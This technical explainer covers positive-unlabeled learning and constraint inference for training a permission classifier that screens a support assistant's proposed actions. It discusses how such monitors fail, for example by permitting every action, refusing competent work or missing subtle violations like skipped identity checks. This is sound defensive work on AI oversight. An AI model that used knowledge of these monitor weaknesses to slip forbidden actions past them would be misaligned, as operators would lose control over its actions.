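The selected version of Holistic-PU accepted 99.5% of the positives, but only 50.1% of the items it accepted were positive. Half the images were positive, so it also accepted about 99% of the negatives. The choice was unlikely to be due to chance, because the two versions should have had proxy accuracies of about 1.00 and 1.32. An operator could notice this failure without any labels, because the classifier would accept almost the entire pool.

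Selecting models by proxy AUC produced good rankings but bad cutoffs. Selecting the model this way for P3MIX-E, a method that trains on blends of items, gave an AUC of 92.6%, compared with 89.6% when selecting by oracle accuracy. But the classifier accepted every image, so its accuracy was 50%. On ImageNette (Case 1), VPU had an AUC of 82.4% but found fewer than 0.1% of the positives. A permission classifier that failed like P3MIX-E would permit every action, and one that failed like VPU would permit almost none, even though both would rank actions fairly well. Resetting the threshold on held-out positives could fix either problem.

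No algorithm won throughout. With proxy accuracy choosing the models, each of the four image tasks had a different winner.

| Accuracy (%) | Best algorithm | Dist-PU, corrected | uPU | uPU, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Case 1 | Dist-PU, corrected: 87.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Case 2 | PUSB, corrected: 79.1 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 77.2 |
| ImageNette, Case 1 | P3MIX-C: 78.8 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 75.0 |
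| ImageNette, Case 2 | CVIR: 76.6 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 72.6 |

PUSB is a 2019 method for biased labels, P3MIX-C is related to P3MIX-E, and CVIR is the training method that Garg and colleagues published alongside best bin estimation. The winning margins were mostly small. P3MIX-C beat CVIR on ImageNette (Case 1) by 0.03 points, but its accuracy varied by 1.6 points between divisions of the data. The corrected version of the 2015 method uPU came within about 4 points of the winner on all four tasks. An operator would probably gain more from trying several methods on the log than from looking for the best one in a published table.

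### Correcting for internal label shift

One-sample labeling leaves the pool with a smaller share of permitted actions than live traffic has (54.5% instead of 60% in the running example), and the "corrected" entries adjust for this. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch internal label shift. *Single-sample versus case-control sampling schemes for Positive Unlabeled data* (Mielniczuk and Wawrzeńczyk, 2023) had already shown that two-sample methods perform worse on one-sample data, though Wang and colleagues present their analysis as the first to identify the mismatch.

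uPU shows how the damage occurs. It subtracts the permitted actions' part of the pool loss on the assumption that they make up 60% of the pool. If they are only 54.5%, it subtracts too much. The estimated risk then contains −0.055 times the loss that permitted actions would incur under the label "forbidden". With the logistic loss, which has no upper limit, training can keep lowering the estimate by making the network ever more confident about permitted actions.

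The shift gets worse as supervisors label a larger share of the permitted actions. In the experiments, uncorrected two-sample methods consistently became less accurate as the number of labeled positives rose, even though the extra labels were all correct.

Putting the labeled positives back into the pool fixes this. The training loop then uses each of them twice, once as a positive and once as an ordinary pool item. Labeled actions should make up the same share of the pool items in each training batch as they do of the log, which is 12% in the running example.

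An operator can get the same effect by leaving the pool alone and changing the weights in the risk formula. Let a and b be the average losses on the labeled actions under the labels "permitted" and "forbidden", and let u be the average loss on the remaining pool when every label is "forbidden". Then

risk = πa − (1 − c)πb + (1 − cπ)u

With π = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the weights on a, b and u are 0.6, −0.48 and 0.88. If each mistake counts as 1, a perfect classifier has a = 0, b = 1 and u = 480/880. The formula correctly gives a risk of zero, whereas the uncorrected one gives −0.055.

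On CIFAR-10 (Case 1), the correction raised uPU's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9%. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer negatives. The published precision and recall imply that the share of negatives accepted fell from about 24% to about 15%, while the share of positives accepted rose from 84% to 86%. But the correction lowered Dist-PU's accuracy from 64.0% to 60.4% on ImageNette (Case 2), and by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 (Case 2).

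Model selection needs the same adjustment. For one-sample data, the second term of proxy accuracy is the share of items the classifier refuses in the held-out positives and the held-out pool combined. An operator who used the pool alone would estimate a perfect classifier's accuracy at 105.5%. But if staff recorded the demonstrations separately, the log is representative on its own, and adding 120 permitted actions to it would raise the share of permitted actions from 60% to 64%. So the operator has to know where the labels came from before applying the adjustment.

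### What label frequency and selection bias change

*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same 2026 conference, compared 18 methods on 8 data sets in 2,880 evaluations. It tested how robust each method was to changes in the label frequency and in how positives were selected for labeling.

Papernotes' *PU-Bench* gives more detail, but it appears to be a machine-made summary of the paper, so its figures deserve some caution. The main comparison used two-sample data, SCAR labels and a label frequency of 0.1. Here too, no method was best on every dataset. LBE-PU, which models labeling bias, reached 97.2% on handwritten digits, slightly above the 96.5% of a fully supervised classifier. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, it reached only 65.8%, compared with 75.0% for Dist-PU and 82.0% for the supervised classifier. The older nnPU remained competitive across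 different kinds of data. VAE-PU, which models how the data arise, needed 7 to 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and scored 49% on CIFAR-10.

The testers then varied the label frequency from 0.01 to 0.9. Methods that minimize an estimated risk and methods that use pseudo-labels nearly reached their full performance before the frequency reached 0.1. If that holds for permission logs, an operator whose staff have demonstrated a sixth of the permitted actions may gain little from more demonstrations of the same kind.

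Selection bias did more harm. Some of the benchmark's labeling schemes favored obvious positives and one favored borderline ones, and Papernotes reports that all the methods lost performance under them. At a label frequency of 0.05, two methods designed for biased labels, PUSB and LBE-PU, lost less than the rest. At 0.5, methods that assume SCAR, such as VPU, could outperform the specialized ones. Demonstrations usually cover a small share of permitted actions and are seldom chosen at random, so an operator is more likely to face conditions where a bias correction helps.

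Wang and colleagues criticize the benchmark for using validation data with true labels, and according to Papernotes it also treats π as known. An operator may not have these labels or know π. The benchmark's rankings therefore show how the methods compare after tuning with labels, and they may differ for an operator who has to tune with proxies.

### A testing checklist

1. Divide the demonstrations into three parts before training, for fitting models, choosing between them and setting the threshold. A threshold based on demonstrations that already helped to choose the model will refuse more permitted actions than promised. With 120 demonstrations, the last part might contain 30, and the conformal rule then refuses only actions that score below all 30.
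2. If the labels came from within the log, return the labeled actions to the pool for both training and validation.
3. Choose the model by proxy AUC if the threshold will be set separately, and by proxy accuracy if the model's own cutoff will stay.
4. Repeat any choice that uses π at both ends of its estimated range. If the choice changes, prefer the model with fewer false permits, or review some actions to narrow the range.
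5. Set the threshold on the third part of the demonstrations, and report false refusals for each kind of action.
6. Look for impossible results. An estimated accuracy above 100% or a clearly negative share of false permits means that π is wrong, the demonstrations are biased or the pool is not what it seems. A model that accepts nearly the whole pool has failed unless π is close to 1.
7. Write some actions that the policy plainly forbids, such as deleting an account nobody asked to close, and check that the classifier refuses them. Passing this test doesn't reveal the error rate on real traffic, since invented violations may be easier to recognize than real ones.
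8. Have someone who knows the policy audit a random sample of real actions.

Like the random review for estimating π, the audit doesn't depend on how staff chose the demonstrations. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 of the 620 logged actions that the classifier accepts and finds that 8 are forbidden. The 95% interval for the forbidden share is about 4% to 15%, or 25 to 93 false permits in the log. This is narrower than the range of 0 to about 170 implied by the estimates of π.

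With audited negatives, the operator can also apply the conformal rule to forbidden actions, which limits false permits. If the supervisor has found 19 forbidden actions by reviewing the log at random, the operator can accept only actions that score higher than all 19. A new forbidden action from the same source then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being accepted, again on average over the possible samples. Finding 19 forbidden actions would take about 48 reviews at π = 0.6 and about 380 at π = 0.95.

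The rule may refuse many permitted actions, which the held-out demonstrations will show. It also covers only the kinds of violation in the log, in the proportions found there. If the assistant gains the ability to change bank details, the 19 old violations provide no evidence of how the classifier will score new violations of that kind.

A handful of negatives is usually more useful for testing than for training. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016) reports an experiment with two classifiers, one trained on positives and an unlabeled pool, the other on five negatives and an unlabeled pool. As the pool grew, the first classifier's errors fell, while the second's fluctuated at random. The paper suggests that five negatives were too few to be informative, even with 300 unlabeled items. An operator who later collects enough negatives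 to train on should keep the audited ones out of the training set, because testing a classifier on examples it was trained on would overstate its performance.

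## Turning demonstrations into training data for a permission classifier

The methods described so far all start from a table of items, each with features and perhaps a label. To build this table from a recording of staff at work, the operator has to decide what counts as one item and where the unlabeled items come from. Both choices affect what the classifier learns.

### Choosing the unit

Suppose a demonstration contains a call to the payment software to refund $40 on order 5512. The customer who placed the order had logged in and reported a lost parcel. The same call would be forbidden if a stranger had asked for it, or if someone had already refunded the order. A classifier that receives only the call gets the same input in all three cases, so it has to give the same answer.

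The operator can add context, such as whether the caller owns the order, whether the caller has proved their identity and whether the order already has a refund. These facts separate the three cases, but they also split the 40 demonstrated small refunds into up to eight groups, an average of five per group. If a group has no demonstrations, refunds of that kind may be forbidden or just rare.

A full transcript gives the classifier more context but can lead it to ignore the call. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning*, trained a classifier on robot recordings and found that it effectively ignored the robot's action when the input also included the raw observation. The observation contained far more numbers than the action, so they compressed the observation before giving it to the classifier. A transcript of several thousand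 words next to a call with two arguments would probably cause the same problem.

Some rules apply to several calls together. Five $50 refunds on one order total $250, which the policy forbids as a large refund, even though each refund is small on its own. The operator can still classify calls one at a time by adding the total refunded so far to the context, but only if the operator knows which past events matter. Otherwise the method has to learn from sequences, as *ILCL* (2025) does for constraints on how events follow one another.

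If the operator classifies whole sessions, and the 120 demonstrated actions come from six sessions, there are only six positive examples, and a new session can be judged only after its calls have run. Averaging over a session also hides single violations. If 19 calls score 0.95 and an account deletion scores 0.05, the session averages 0.905 and passes. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues average the scores of all the steps in a recording and give every step the same label, because the same person or program made the whole recording. Permission can change at any step, so for a check that runs before each action, the call with its context is usually the better unit to classify.

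### Choosing the pool

The pool in the running example consists of the assistant's own proposals, so a "negative" is an action that this assistant proposes but is not permitted to take, which is what the operator wants to detect. But the share of positives, π, changes whenever the assistant changes. If retraining removes three quarters of the forbidden proposals, the same traffic produces 600 permitted actions and 100 forbidden ones, and π rises from 0.6 to 0.86. An operator who kept π at 0.6 would refuse too many of the uncertain cases.

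As an assistant improves, it also stops producing examples of its earlier mistakes. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) alternate between training a robot and training a classifier on the robot's latest movements. They warn that such a classifier tends to stop marking regions as forbidden once the robot no longer visits them. They therefore store the likely violations from each round and include them in all later training. An operator can likewise keep likely violations from old logs and include them when retraining the permission classifier.

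Logs from other users or other tasks are often larger, but they change the meaning of "negative". In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) trained simulated robots using a pool of 200,000 steps from an expert and a million from random behavior. They set π to 0.2, while the expert's actual share was about 17%. A negative in such a pool is a step that doesn't help with the task. A warehouse team's log would be full of actions irrelevant to customer support, and a manager's log would contain $300 refunds that the manager is allowed to issue. A classifier trained on these logs may learn to recognize support work instead of permitted actions.

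The operator can also generate a pool of examples. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues made artificial negatives by pairing situations with actions from other moments or with random actions. *CounterAlign* (2026) combines an instruction and an action performed under it from one robot recording with the robot's observations from another. It treats these combinations as unlabeled and keeps only those that pass similarity thresholds.

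With generated data, π depends on how the actions are generated, so it isn't an estimate of π for live traffic. Suppose the operator pairs each customer's request with a kind of action drawn at random from the demonstrations, applied to that customer's own order. Two thirds of the demonstrations are lookups, so at least two thirds of the generated actions are permitted, and labeling them all as negative would mislabel most of them. If the operator also copies the order number from the session the action was drawn from, nearly every generated action touches another customer's order, and π falls close to zero.

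### What demonstrators leave out

People who show how a task is done tend to choose an efficient method and an ordinary case. An assistant might look up an order four times before refunding it, or pay a refund in two installments. Both may be permitted, but no one would demonstrate them. Emergency actions can be missing because they are rare. Suppose 1% of permitted actions are account freezes after suspected fraud. Even if the 120 demonstrations were a random sample of permitted actions, there would be a 30% chance that none was a freeze. If nobody simulated a fraud on the training system, a freeze had no chance of appearing, and propensity weights cannot correct for its absence.

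All of this violates SCAR, the assumption that every permitted action is equally likely to carry a label. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) explain that, for demonstrations, SCAR requires the expert and the agent to behave alike wherever both are permitted to go, so that the situations the expert visits more often are also the ones the agent visits more often. That may hold for a robot that runs around a track in the one sensible way, but it is unlikely to hold for an assistant with many acceptable ways to answer a customer.

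In their later paper, Peng and Billard say the assumption may be unrealistic and use a two-step method instead. It marks the agent's states as forbidden if they lie far from every demonstrated state, then trains a classifier on these and the demonstrations. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid tall cylinders, and evaluated the classifier on points spread evenly through the space. In one version of the method, the classifier found 94% of the forbidden points, but 52% of the points it marked as forbidden were actually permitted. The arm still broke the true constraint in fewer than 1% of its steps. An arm needs only one clear path to its target, so it can lose a lot of permitted space and still do its job, but a support assistant that refused so many permitted actions would fail many customers.

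The operator can reduce the gaps by choosing what staff demonstrate. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that repeatedly picks a start and goal for a demonstrator to connect, so that each new demonstration reduces uncertainty about the constraints. It does not need demonstrations of violations. For the support assistant, the operator could stage a suspected fraud, a duplicate charge and a system outage. These cases will be more common among the demonstrations than in live traffic, so the operator should record how many of each kind staff were asked to handle.

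### Counting sessions instead of steps

Steps within one session resemble one another, because the same person is helping the same customer with the same problem. If the 120 demonstrated actions come from six sessions of 20, they contain much less information than 120 independent examples. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. With m steps in each session and a correlation of r between steps in the same session, the effective number of examples is

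total steps / (1 + (m − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, the 120 steps are equivalent to 120/10.5, or about 11 independent examples. At r = 0.1 they are equivalent to about 41, and if every step repeated the others in its session, they would be equivalent to 6. The correlation depends on what the operator is measuring, and six sessions are too few to estimate it well.

Dependence also makes tests on held-out data misleading. If the operator splits the steps at random, most held-out steps have near-copies in the training set, so the classifier appears to refuse fewer permitted actions than it will in live use. The operator should keep each session whole, and it is safer to keep all of an employee's sessions on the same side of the split.

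The conformal rule for setting a threshold needs a similar change, because it assumes that a new action is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Whole sessions may meet that assumption, although steps from a new session do not. The operator can therefore compare the lowest score in a new session with the lowest score in each held-out session. Limiting false refusals to 5% of permitted sessions then requires at least 19 held-out sessions. With six, even a threshold below every held-out score only guarantees a false refusal rate of at most one in seven sessions.

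Peng and Billard make a related adjustment when they measure how far a new state lies from the demonstrations. They recommend comparing it with only its one to three nearest neighbors, because the demonstrated states are consecutive points on the same paths.

### Mistakes in the demonstrations

PU learning normally assumes that every labeled item is truly positive, but staff make mistakes. The harm a mistake does depends on how common that kind of action is in the log. Suppose 6 of the 120 demonstrations are large refunds that staff should not have issued. Large refunds then make up 5% of the demonstrations and 25% of the log, so their share of the log is 5 times their share of the demonstrations. With π = 0.6, uPU training with the sigmoid loss favors accepting a kind of action only if this ratio is below 1.2, so the classifier still refuses large refunds.

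Now suppose the six mistakes are refunds to a card other than the one that paid, and the log contains only 5 such refunds. They make up 5% of the demonstrations but 0.5% of the log, a log-to-demonstration ratio of 0.1, so training favors accepting them. An estimator that takes the lowest ratio would also give π = 0.1 instead of 0.6. Mistaken demonstrations are therefore more dangerous when the action is rare in the log, and a supervisor who checks demonstrations should start with the kinds of action that are more common in them than in the log.

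Imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying demonstrations, has several methods for handling recordings of mixed quality. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *MisoDICE*, use a large language model and preference learning to pick out expert-quality recordings before the agents imitate them. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) keeps only sequences in which 2, 3, 5 or 10 consecutive actions received a positive verbal label, and requiring a longer run gives a purer set. Applied to a support log, this filter would also discard any permitted action that tends to occur on its own.

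Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reverse the usual roles by treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture. They assume that part of this mixture resembles the agent's current behavior, and subtracting that part leaves the demonstrations that the agent should copy next. Early in training the agent performs badly, so the subtraction mostly removes bad demonstrations. This works when demonstrations are bad because the demonstrator lacked skill. But if the assistant never issued refunds to the wrong card, the method would not remove demonstrations of such refunds, because they would not resemble the assistant's behavior.

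### Treating an agent's behavior as unlabeled

Researchers brought PU learning into imitation learning to address a problem with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016. GAIL trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the expert's behavior from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Most current software labels the expert's behavior 1 and the agent's behavior 0, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).

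That labeling makes sense while the agent is acting at random. Once the agent succeeds at the task, the discriminator learns to mark the agent's successes as failures. If demonstrations and proposals have equal total weight, the optimal discriminator's score for a kind of action is the action's share of the demonstrations divided by the sum of its shares in both sets. In the support log, lookups score 0.667/(0.667 + 0.4) = 0.625. If the assistant improves until its proposals have the same mix as the demonstrations, lookups score 0.5, even though the policy on lookups hasn't changed.

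In practice the score can fall much further. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that a discriminator which can no longer separate the two by behavior will turn to irrelevant details, such as lighting. They proposed treating the agent's behavior as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures and training the discriminator with nnPU. They tested this on three simulated tasks, with the discriminator working from camera images:

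- walking on two legs, with 50 demonstrations
- lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, with 50
- stacking a red block on a blue one, with 200

All versions came close to the expert at walking. On lifting, the original GAIL failed, and an improved version that randomly altered the images during training did better. The PU version learned faster than both and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, the improved GAIL began to overfit after 10 million steps, and the PU version beat it by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance.

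Tests of the discriminators on the lifting task suggest why. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator kept recognizing the demonstrations it had trained on but recognized fewer and fewer of those held out. The PU discriminator kept recognizing all the demonstrations in both sets and rejected nearly all of a set of known failures. The share of the agent's behavior it accepted also rose as the agent improved, ending near 0.5, the chosen value of π. This last result is weaker evidence because π is an input that partly determines how much the discriminator accepts.

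Xu and Denil also changed the shape of some irrelevant blocks between the demonstrations and the agent's environment, so that those blocks alone showed where an image came from. The PU versions still did better than GAIL. An operator faces this situation when staff record demonstrations on a training system but the log comes from live service, because a test account number would identify the source just as easily.

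The method depends on choosing π well. The discriminator rejected everything when Xu and Denil set π too low and accepted everything when they set it too high. They searched for good settings and chose 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. They also pointed out that π should rise as the agent improves, but kept it fixed. *Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (2022) also leaves π as a setting to tune. Researchers using a simulator can tune π by measuring performance at each setting. The operator of a permission classifier has no such measure, so they need to estimate π separately.

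### Later methods and their results

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to stored recordings, so the agent did not need to act during training. The study used 8,000 recordings for each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm, about a quarter of them successful. A model learned to reward states that looked like the demonstrations, and a second algorithm used those rewards to train the agent. The table gives average returns on two of the tasks.

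| Training method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Copy every recording | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the pool | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU learning | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with PU learning | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

PU learning helped on both tasks, and treating the whole pool as failures worked worst on one of them. However, the test was easier than real life because Żołna and colleagues drew the demonstrations at random from the successful recordings, which nearly guaranteed that SCAR held.

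They also tried another correction, which prevents the reward model from using the first ten observations of an episode, before anything meaningful has happened, to distinguish demonstrations from the pool. It did slightly better than PU learning on the sliding task (224) and much worse on stacking (178). The opening calls of a support session could serve the same purpose, because a classifier that can separate demonstrations from live traffic that early has probably found a shortcut.

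Recent work has applied the approach to other kinds of agent. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses nnPU for agents that learn to reach many goals from stored data. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies PU learning to language models. For each question, a large model supplies one answer as the positive example, and the small model's own answers are treated as unlabeled because some of them may be just as good. An operator often has the same kind of data, with one demonstrated response to each request and several alternatives from the assistant.

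*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds explicitly undesirable recordings as negative examples alongside expert and unlabeled ones. In its simulated walking and running tasks, it used one expert recording and ten undesirable ones. The undesirable recordings came from random or mediocre behavior, though, so they are examples of poor performance rather than rule violations.

### Resembling the demonstrator and being permitted

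Nearly all of these methods measure success by how well the agent performs the task. An imitating agent can perform well if it finds one good way to do each job, so discarding other acceptable ways does little harm and can even help. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues defined a positive as anything recorded by one chosen expert. In some tests the pool also contained a second expert, about equally skilled but with different habits, so everything the second expert did counted as negative.

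By that standard their classifier was excellent, assigning 99.7% of the recordings correctly when two experts controlled a simulated humanoid, compared with 94.9% for nnPU. An agent that copied only the recordings the classifier selected scored 0.85, while one that copied both experts scored 0.69, probably because averaging two different habits produces a movement that neither expert would make. Rejecting the second expert therefore helped imitation, but a permission classifier that did the same would refuse every action of a competent employee who works differently from the demonstrator.

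Favoring close resemblance to an expert can be too strict even for imitation learning. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that methods which weight recordings by their closeness to the expert's waste good ones that differ. Its method instead weights a recorded action by whether it improves on what the agent would do. This is less strict but still measures quality rather than permission, so it could favor a forbidden $300 refund that pleases a customer more than any permitted action.

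Scoring calls by their resemblance to demonstrations can also be too lenient. The $40 refund to a stranger matches a demonstrated call in every detail except who asked, so it would get a high imitation score. Two $20 refunds to the rightful customer might score poorly because no one demonstrated them.

When reviewers label part of the pool, the operator should ask them whether the company allows each action. If they are asked whether they would have taken the action themselves, their answers will describe good practice, and the classifier will learn to refuse clumsy but harmless work. The operator should also show reviewers the same context that the classifier will receive.

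## Inferring forbidden actions from what demonstrators passed up

An action can be missing from the demonstrations because a rule forbids it or because nobody had any use for it. The demonstrations sometimes contain evidence of which. Suppose staff spend two minutes checking the caller's identity before every refund, although the payment software would issue the refund without the check. If they were trying to finish quickly, a rule probably stopped them from skipping it. Staff also never look up the same order four times, but doing so would have been slower, so no rule is needed to explain its absence.

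Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea with two bridges in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The lower bridge is a quicker way to the goal, but a lion is standing on it, so an expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. An observer who sees the expert take the longer route, and knows only that the expert wants to arrive quickly, can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge. This inference only works if the observer knows the goal and the expert pursues it well and knows about the quicker route.

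### A detour on a small grid

A robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and its demonstrator always takes a shortest permitted route. The direct route from the left end of the middle row to the right end takes two steps, but the demonstrator goes along the top row, which takes four.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Middle row | start | forbidden | goal |
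| Bottom row | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

The five cells on the demonstrated route are permitted. Only one route is shorter, and the central cell is the only new cell on it, so that cell must be forbidden. The route through the bottom row also takes four steps, so the demonstrator had no reason to prefer it, and we learn nothing about the row's three cells.

If the grid had a fourth column, the direct route would cross two cells between the start and the goal. A detour would then show that at least one of them is forbidden, but not which. A second task, getting from the cell above the first of the two to the cell below it, might show which one. If the demonstrator went straight down, the first cell must be permitted, so the second must be forbidden. If the demonstrator went around on the right, through the second cell, the first must be forbidden and the second permitted.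 If the demonstrator went around on the left, the first must be forbidden, but the second would stay undetermined, because the first cell alone explains both detours.

### Solving for the forbidden cells

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It works with trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. It requires the quantity to be minimized (trajectory length, for example), a model of how the robot moves, and any known limits such as a top speed.

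1. For each demonstration, sample many cheaper trajectories that have the same start and goal and obey every known limit.
2. Divide the space into cells and give each cell a variable, which is 0 if the cell is safe and 1 if it is unsafe.
3. Require the variables along each demonstration to add up to 0, and those along each cheaper trajectory to add up to at least 1.
4. Have an integer-programming solver find values that meet all these requirements.

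Finding trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstrator's is the hardest part. The algorithm uses hit-and-run sampling, which starts from one valid trajectory, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it valid, and repeats from the new trajectory.

A trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the demonstrator's objective is weak evidence if it crosses ten unknown cells. It rules out only the case in which all ten are safe, which is one of 1,024 combinations. Chou and colleagues therefore also hold most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short piece of it. If only one point changes and the new trajectory scores better, the cell containing the new point must be unsafe.

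The requirements usually have many solutions. To find the cells that are certainly unsafe, the algorithm marks one cell at a time as safe and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, the cell is unsafe in every solution. An operator who wants a single best guess can instead add a preference to the solver, such as one for solutions in which neighboring cells agree, but that guess isn't guaranteed to be correct.

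In one test, the forbidden cells formed a U on a 5 × 5 grid, and the robot could also move diagonally. Before any demonstration, about 33.6 million sets of forbidden cells were possible. The table shows how many remained.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrated cells | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the cheaper routes | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

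Counting the higher-reward routes that demonstrators passed up as evidence reduces the number of candidate sets of forbidden cells left at the end from 256 to 3. These three sets differ only in two cells, and no further task could distinguish them, because every higher-reward route through one of those cells also passes through the other.

Chou and colleagues also proved a limit on what the method can infer. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, every state that the method can prove unsafe lies within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. A trajectory that goes deeper must already have landed on an unsafe state nearer the edge, and that state is enough to explain why the demonstrator avoided the trajectory. For continuous motion, only the edge can be proved unsafe. By the same reasoning, if staff avoid an entire screen of the company's software, we can infer at most that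 opening the screen is forbidden, not which of its buttons are.

The cost function can further limit what can be learned. When cost is path length, no route is shorter than a straight stretch of a demonstration, so that stretch gives no evidence about whether the cells on either side are forbidden.

People rarely find the optimal route, so the method has to allow for imperfect demonstrations. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The error was higher than in their other experiments, as they expected.

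### Choosing the most likely constraint

Many sets of forbidden cells can remain after this process, and the requirements alone don't rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how likely each set makes the demonstrations. They assume that a demonstrator never takes a forbidden trajectory and takes any other with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so trajectories with higher rewards are more likely but not certain.

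We can apply this to the three-column grid with a reward of −1 per step, counting only the direct route and the routes along the top and bottom rows. If nothing is forbidden, the direct route has a probability of 79% and the other two have about 11% each. Forbidding the central cell raises the probability of the demonstrated top route to 50%, while forbidding the bottom row raises it only to 12%. A ban on the central cell therefore explains the demonstration better.

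The method looks for the constraint that eliminates the most probability without eliminating any demonstration. Without another restriction, it would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. On the grid, for example, forbidding the bottom row as well as the central cell raises the probability of the top route from 50% to 100%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that penalizes larger constraint sets. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when the fit improves by less than a chosen threshold.

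In a test on a 9 × 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been permitted. Similarly, deleting a customer's account rarely helps to resolve a request, so its absence from the demonstrations is weak evidence of a rule against it, however important that rule is.

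In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had first estimated the walkers' reward from walks across the empty floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also marked three cells outside it.

This method rejects any constraint that a demonstration violates, so it never forbids a demonstrated state. But if one employee skips the identity check once, the method can no longer learn that the check is required.

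Anwar and colleagues' extension of the approach to continuous spaces lacks this protection. A neural network gives each combination of state and action a score from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). Training raises the scores along the demonstrations and lowers them along trajectories from an agent that pursues the reward under the constraint learned so far. If a kind of action occurs a times in an average demonstration and b times in an average agent trajectory, the net adjustment to its score is proportional to a − b. For example, if staff look up an order once per session and the agent does so twice, training lowers the score of lookups, even though every demonstration contains one.

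Peng and Billard regard this conflict as a weakness of the method. It slows training whenever the agent and the demonstrators visit the same states, and it can lead the network to forbid some of the states that the demonstrators visited, as happened in their test with a simulated robot arm.

### Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning

Peng and Billard's method, Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning (PUCL), treats the demonstrated states as positives and the agent's states as the unlabeled pool. Each round has seven steps:

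1. Train the agent to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding whatever the classifier currently forbids.
2. Run the agent from the starting point of each demonstration.
3. Keep only the runs that earn more than the demonstration by a set margin.
4. For each state in these runs, measure the average distance to the nearest demonstrated states, and mark the state as likely forbidden if the distance exceeds a threshold, d_r.
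5. From each run, add the state closest to those already marked, since it probably lies between the marked region and the true boundary.
6. Train a neural network to separate the demonstrated states from the states marked in this round and all earlier ones.
7. Save the newly marked states in a memory buffer, and start again.

Peng and Billard call the third step the policy filter, and its margin allows for imperfect demonstrators. They assume that a demonstration earns at least a share 1 − δ of the best permitted return. If δ is 0.03 and the demonstration earned 97 points, no permitted run can earn more than 100, so the filter keeps only runs with at least 100. (The formula works only if returns are positive. If the reward is minus the distance traveled, the same formula keeps runs up to about 3% longer than the demonstration, so the margin has to be applied the other way.)

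A run that passes the filter has probably broken a rule, but most of its states may be permitted. For example, an assistant might find a customer's order by email address, skip the identity check and issue the refund. The filter would flag the session as suspiciously fast but would not identify which step was the violation. If staff always search by order number, the distance test in the next step may also mark the email search.

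The distance test is a form of two-step PU training. Peng and Billard chose it so they would not have to assume SCAR. A tempting shortcut can make the agent and the demonstrators behave differently even in permitted places. If a long corridor leads to a forbidden cell, the agent walks down the corridor while the demonstrator turns off before entering the corridor. The corridor is then common in the pool and rare in the demonstrations, so a method that assumes SCAR would tend to forbid it.

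But with the distance test, the result again depends partly on where the demonstrators went. The end of the corridor is also far from every demonstration, so a low threshold marks it as forbidden. This may partly explain why about half of the points that PUCL forbade in the cylinder task were actually permitted.

The threshold largely determines how much of the state space the classifier forbids. With a threshold of zero, the classifier forbids nearly every state that nobody demonstrated. If the threshold is too high, the classifier misses violations that closely resemble a demonstration. For example, skipping an identity check changes only one field in a session's record, so a classifier whose threshold allows for ordinary variation might miss it.

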